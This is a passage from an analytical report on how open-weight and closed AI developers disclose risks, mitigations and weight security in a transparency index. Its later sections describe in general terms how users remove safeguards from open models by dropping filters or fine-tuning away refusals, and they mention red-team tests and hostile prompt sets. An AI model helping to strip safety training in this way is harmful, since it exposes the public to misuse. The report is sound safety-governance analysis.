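| List of mitigations | A complete list of post-training mitigations, or a statement that the developer does not reduce risk this way | 3 | 5 |
| Mitigations matched to risks | The main risk that each mitigation addresses, or a statement that the developer does not mitigate risk | 2 | 3 |
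| Effect of mitigations | Risk results before and after mitigation, or a statement that the developer does not reduce risk this way | 1 | 2 |
| Reproducible mitigation evaluation | Open-source code and prompts, or a statement that the developer does not mitigate risk | 0 | 0 |
| Theft prevention | Steps taken to protect the weights, or a statement that there are none | 2 | 6 |

Most companies listed the risks they had considered, but only four published test results for those risks, while 12 of the 13 published results for capabilities. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability results help sell a model, while bad risk results could help someone sue the company.

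### Which developers earned the points

| Developer | Weights | Risks | Model Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 100% | 80% |
| AI21 Labs | Open | 60% | 60% |
| DeepSeek | Open | 20% | 20% |
| Meta | Open | 20% | 0% |
| Alibaba | Open | 0% | 0% |
| **Open mean** | | **40%** | **32%** |
| Anthropic | Closed | 60% | 80% |
| OpenAI | Closed | 60% | 80% |
| Amazon | Closed | 40% | 60% |
| Writer | Closed | 40% | 40% |
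| Google | Closed | 20% | 40% |
| Mistral | Closed | 0% | 20% |
| Midjourney | Closed | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | Closed | 0% | 0% |
| **Closed mean** | | **27.5%** | **40%** |

Without IBM, the open developers' mean score for risks falls to 25 per cent, slightly below the closed mean. Across both subdomains, open developers earned 36 per cent of the available points and closed developers 34 per cent, so release strategy is a poor predictor of how much a company discloses on these subjects.

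Meta earned its single point for listing risks, which cover chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, child safety, and cyberattacks. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* explains why the company earned no more. Meta described its tests and concluded that Llama 4 would not plausibly enable catastrophic cyberattacks, but it did not publish the results behind that conclusion. On mitigations, it referred to "the right level of safety data at each stage" of post-training, which the scorers found too vague.

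Meta also cited Llama Guard, a separate model that screens prompts and answers. The scorers ruled that it was not a post-training mitigation because it works after deployment. The index covers such tools in another subdomain, Downstream Mitigations, where Meta earned four of the five points. Open developers averaged 64 per cent in that subdomain and closed developers 82.5 per cent.

DeepSeek's R1 earned one point in the risks subdomain and one in mitigations. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the first was for disclosing risks including hallucination, privacy, copyright and bias, which the index team compiled from a policy page, the R1 paper and the company's terms of use. The second was for a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for helpful and harmless answers. DeepSeek did not specify which risks this training addressed.

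Alibaba scored no points on risks and mitigations for Qwen 3. The model's technical report names more than 20 capability benchmarks, but the scorers found only "scattered references to general safety considerations", according to Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*.

The index team wrote the reports for both Chinese companies, which may have lowered their scores. A company that writes its own report can state there that it hired no outside evaluators, but few companies would publish this anywhere else. This disadvantage cannot explain the whole gap, because the team also wrote Anthropic's report, and Anthropic earned seven of the ten points. It also doesn't apply to Meta, which wrote its own report.

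### Does the weight-theft indicator suit open developers?

The last indicator in the table covers how a company prevents people from copying or releasing its weights without permission. IBM and AI21 Labs earned this point, as did every closed developer except Midjourney and xAI. On the other mitigation indicators, open developers earned 30 per cent of the points and closed developers 31 per cent, so this indicator accounts for nearly all of the closed developers' lead.

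Theft can still matter to a company that gives its weights away. Before release, a thief could take an unfinished model, or publish a finished one before the developer had completed its safety tests. An open developer may also have stronger models that it never intends to release. IBM's answer covers the period before release, when it kept Granite under access controls, first on its own supercomputer and then in an internal storage system.

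An open developer can also earn the point by stating that it has no protections, so the rule doesn't exclude anyone. But theft is a shorter-lived risk for open developers, because it mostly ends when they release the model. A closed developer has to guard against theft for as long as the model matters, because theft would remove the main barrier between the model and people who want to misuse it. It is therefore reasonable to leave this indicator out when comparing the two groups, though not to drop it from the index.

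The indicator seems to have prompted developers to disclose new information. Wan and colleagues cite earlier research on 16 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including one to secure their model weights. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they were keeping that commitment.

### Earlier editions

Open developers already differed widely in 2023 in how much they disclosed about risks and mitigations. Meta's Llama 2 earned 57 per cent of the points for risks and 60 per cent for mitigations, while Hugging Face's flagship, BLOOMZ, earned none in either subdomain, although the two companies' total scores were almost equal. In 2024 closed developers led in both subdomains.

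The 2025 scores are not directly comparable with these. Wan and colleagues merged the old subdomains on risks, limitations and trustworthiness into one, and added two questions about outside evaluators and the question about theft. A company could previously earn points for describing and demonstrating its mitigations, but now it has to list them all and match them to risks.

Meta's score on mitigations fell from 60 per cent to zero partly because the index's questions became stricter. Meta also disclosed less, because it had published rates of unsafe answers for Llama 2 but gave the scorers no comparable figures for Llama 4.

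### A point for disclosure is not a point for safety

The index gives points for publishing information, regardless of what it shows. A developer whose model failed most of its safety tests would earn the same point for publishing the results as one whose model passed. On seven of the ten indicators, a developer can also earn the point by stating that it did nothing. A company could earn seven points, as many as Anthropic and OpenAI did, with statements that it had, for example, hired no evaluators, mitigated no risks and left its weights unprotected.

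Even IBM's nine points rest on fairly thin evidence about Granite 3.3, the model that the index scored. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* contains results for the earlier Granite 3.0 on AttaQ, a public set of hostile prompts on which higher scores are better. IBM reported scores between 0.81, for leaking personal information, and 0.87, for deception. It also disclosed that it holds back any model that averages less than 0.8.

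IBM also named two security firms, Robust Intelligence and HiddenLayer, that it pays for red teaming (trying to provoke harmful behaviour to find weaknesses). They test "select Granite models" and send the results to IBM. HiddenLayer did its manual testing on Granite's vision model. To satisfy the indicators, a company must identify its evaluators and describe the arrangement, but it doesn't have to publish their findings.

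IBM's point for the effect of mitigations is the most doubtful. IBM wrote that it does not measure risk before mitigation because the model cannot yet follow instructions at that stage and standard tests do not suit it. The scorers accepted this explanation and awarded the point, but they refused the next one, for reproducible mitigation tests, although IBM had given the same answer. Wan and colleagues count IBM among three companies that disclosed evaluations of how well their mitigations work, but IBM's transparency report contains no before-and-after results. Without IBM, the only companies left are Anthropic and OpenAI, which are both closed developers.

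A low score does not mean that a model is dangerous or that its developer never tested it. Meta described several kinds of testing for Llama 4, but without the results, outsiders cannot judge whether the tests were demanding or how the model performed.

### What changes once the weights are public

A company that runs its model as a service can filter requests, block abusive customers and change the model when it finds a fault. It loses these options once other people run the model on their own computers. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that control mechanisms then cannot limit the model's inputs or outputs, and that users can modify the weights. They can leave out a filter such as Llama Guard, or train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests.

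Someone assessing an open model therefore needs to know what it can do without its safeguards. None of the ten indicators covers this directly, but the one on the effect of mitigations comes closest. The index's reporting template includes an invented example in which attempts to obtain misinformation succeed 80 per cent of the time before mitigation and 2 per cent afterwards. The second figure is the more useful guide to what customers of a closed model will encounter, but the first also matters for an open model, because a user who undoes the safety training may restore much of the original behaviour. Even the first figure could understate the risk, since a determined user can also train the model to be more harmful than it was before mitigation.

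Independent testing can partly make up for poor documentation. Anyone can download Granite and the AttaQ prompts and repeat IBM's test, or remove the safeguards and measure the difference. But outsiders usually start testing only after the release, when the developer can no longer recall the model, so generally only the developer's own tests could have stopped the release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no sign in public documents that leading open-weight developers tested their models with the safeguards removed.

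### Newer safety documentation

That finding dates from July 2025, and OpenAI published a counterexample a month later. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-resourced attacker might. OpenAI reported in the model card that even this version did not reach its "High" risk threshold. This is the kind of evidence that matters most for an open model, but it did not affect OpenAI's score, which was for o3.

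DeepSeek also published more about R1 after its release, in a September 2025 *Nature* paper that Gibney (2025) covered in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The *Nature* paper's supplement describes safety tests, including attempts to trick the model into answering harmful requests. The index team cited the supplement for R1's training cost but still marked the model's risk evaluations as "Not disclosed". The tests would probably not have earned the point anyway, because the indicator requires results at release and the paper appeared eight months later. The delay also matters in practice, because people had been downloading the model since January.

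Broader reviews suggest that safety documentation remains patchy. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found that more than 90 per cent covered technical categories, but fewer than half covered many of the safety-critical ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviewed what developers of widely used open models reported about technical safeguards and marked DeepSeek-R1 "No Mention" throughout.

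*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) counted safety-related terms in model cards and found them more often in Meta's and Google's cards than in those for Alibaba's Qwen models. A model's popularity was almost unrelated to how thoroughly its developer had documented it. Counting words is a crude method because a card can discuss safety at length without giving any test results, as Meta's low score in the index illustrates.

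Some developers have since published more. According to IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI*, IBM released machine-readable information about Granite 4.0 and its training data that businesses can use to check the model against their own safety rules. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers risk tests, mitigations and the security of the weights. Among closed developers, xAI scored zero in both subdomains for Grok 3, but *AI Transparency Atlas* found that its documentation for Grok 4.1 focused heavily on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses.

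The index has not scored any models Alibaba or DeepSeek released in 2026, so the zero for Qwen 3 may not describe Alibaba's current practice. Alibaba's practice matters because its models are widely used. Fortune (2026) reported in August that people had downloaded Alibaba's open models more than 3 billion times in six months, compared with 418 million times for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's in 2026.

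Alibaba says others have built more than 300,000 models from Qwen. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* describes a "hidden heritage problem", in which people who build on a model cannot tell whether its safety behaviour comes from an earlier system. Alibaba does not give developers who adapt Qwen 3 a list of the risks it considered or the mitigations it applied, so they cannot easily check whether further training has weakened those mitigations.
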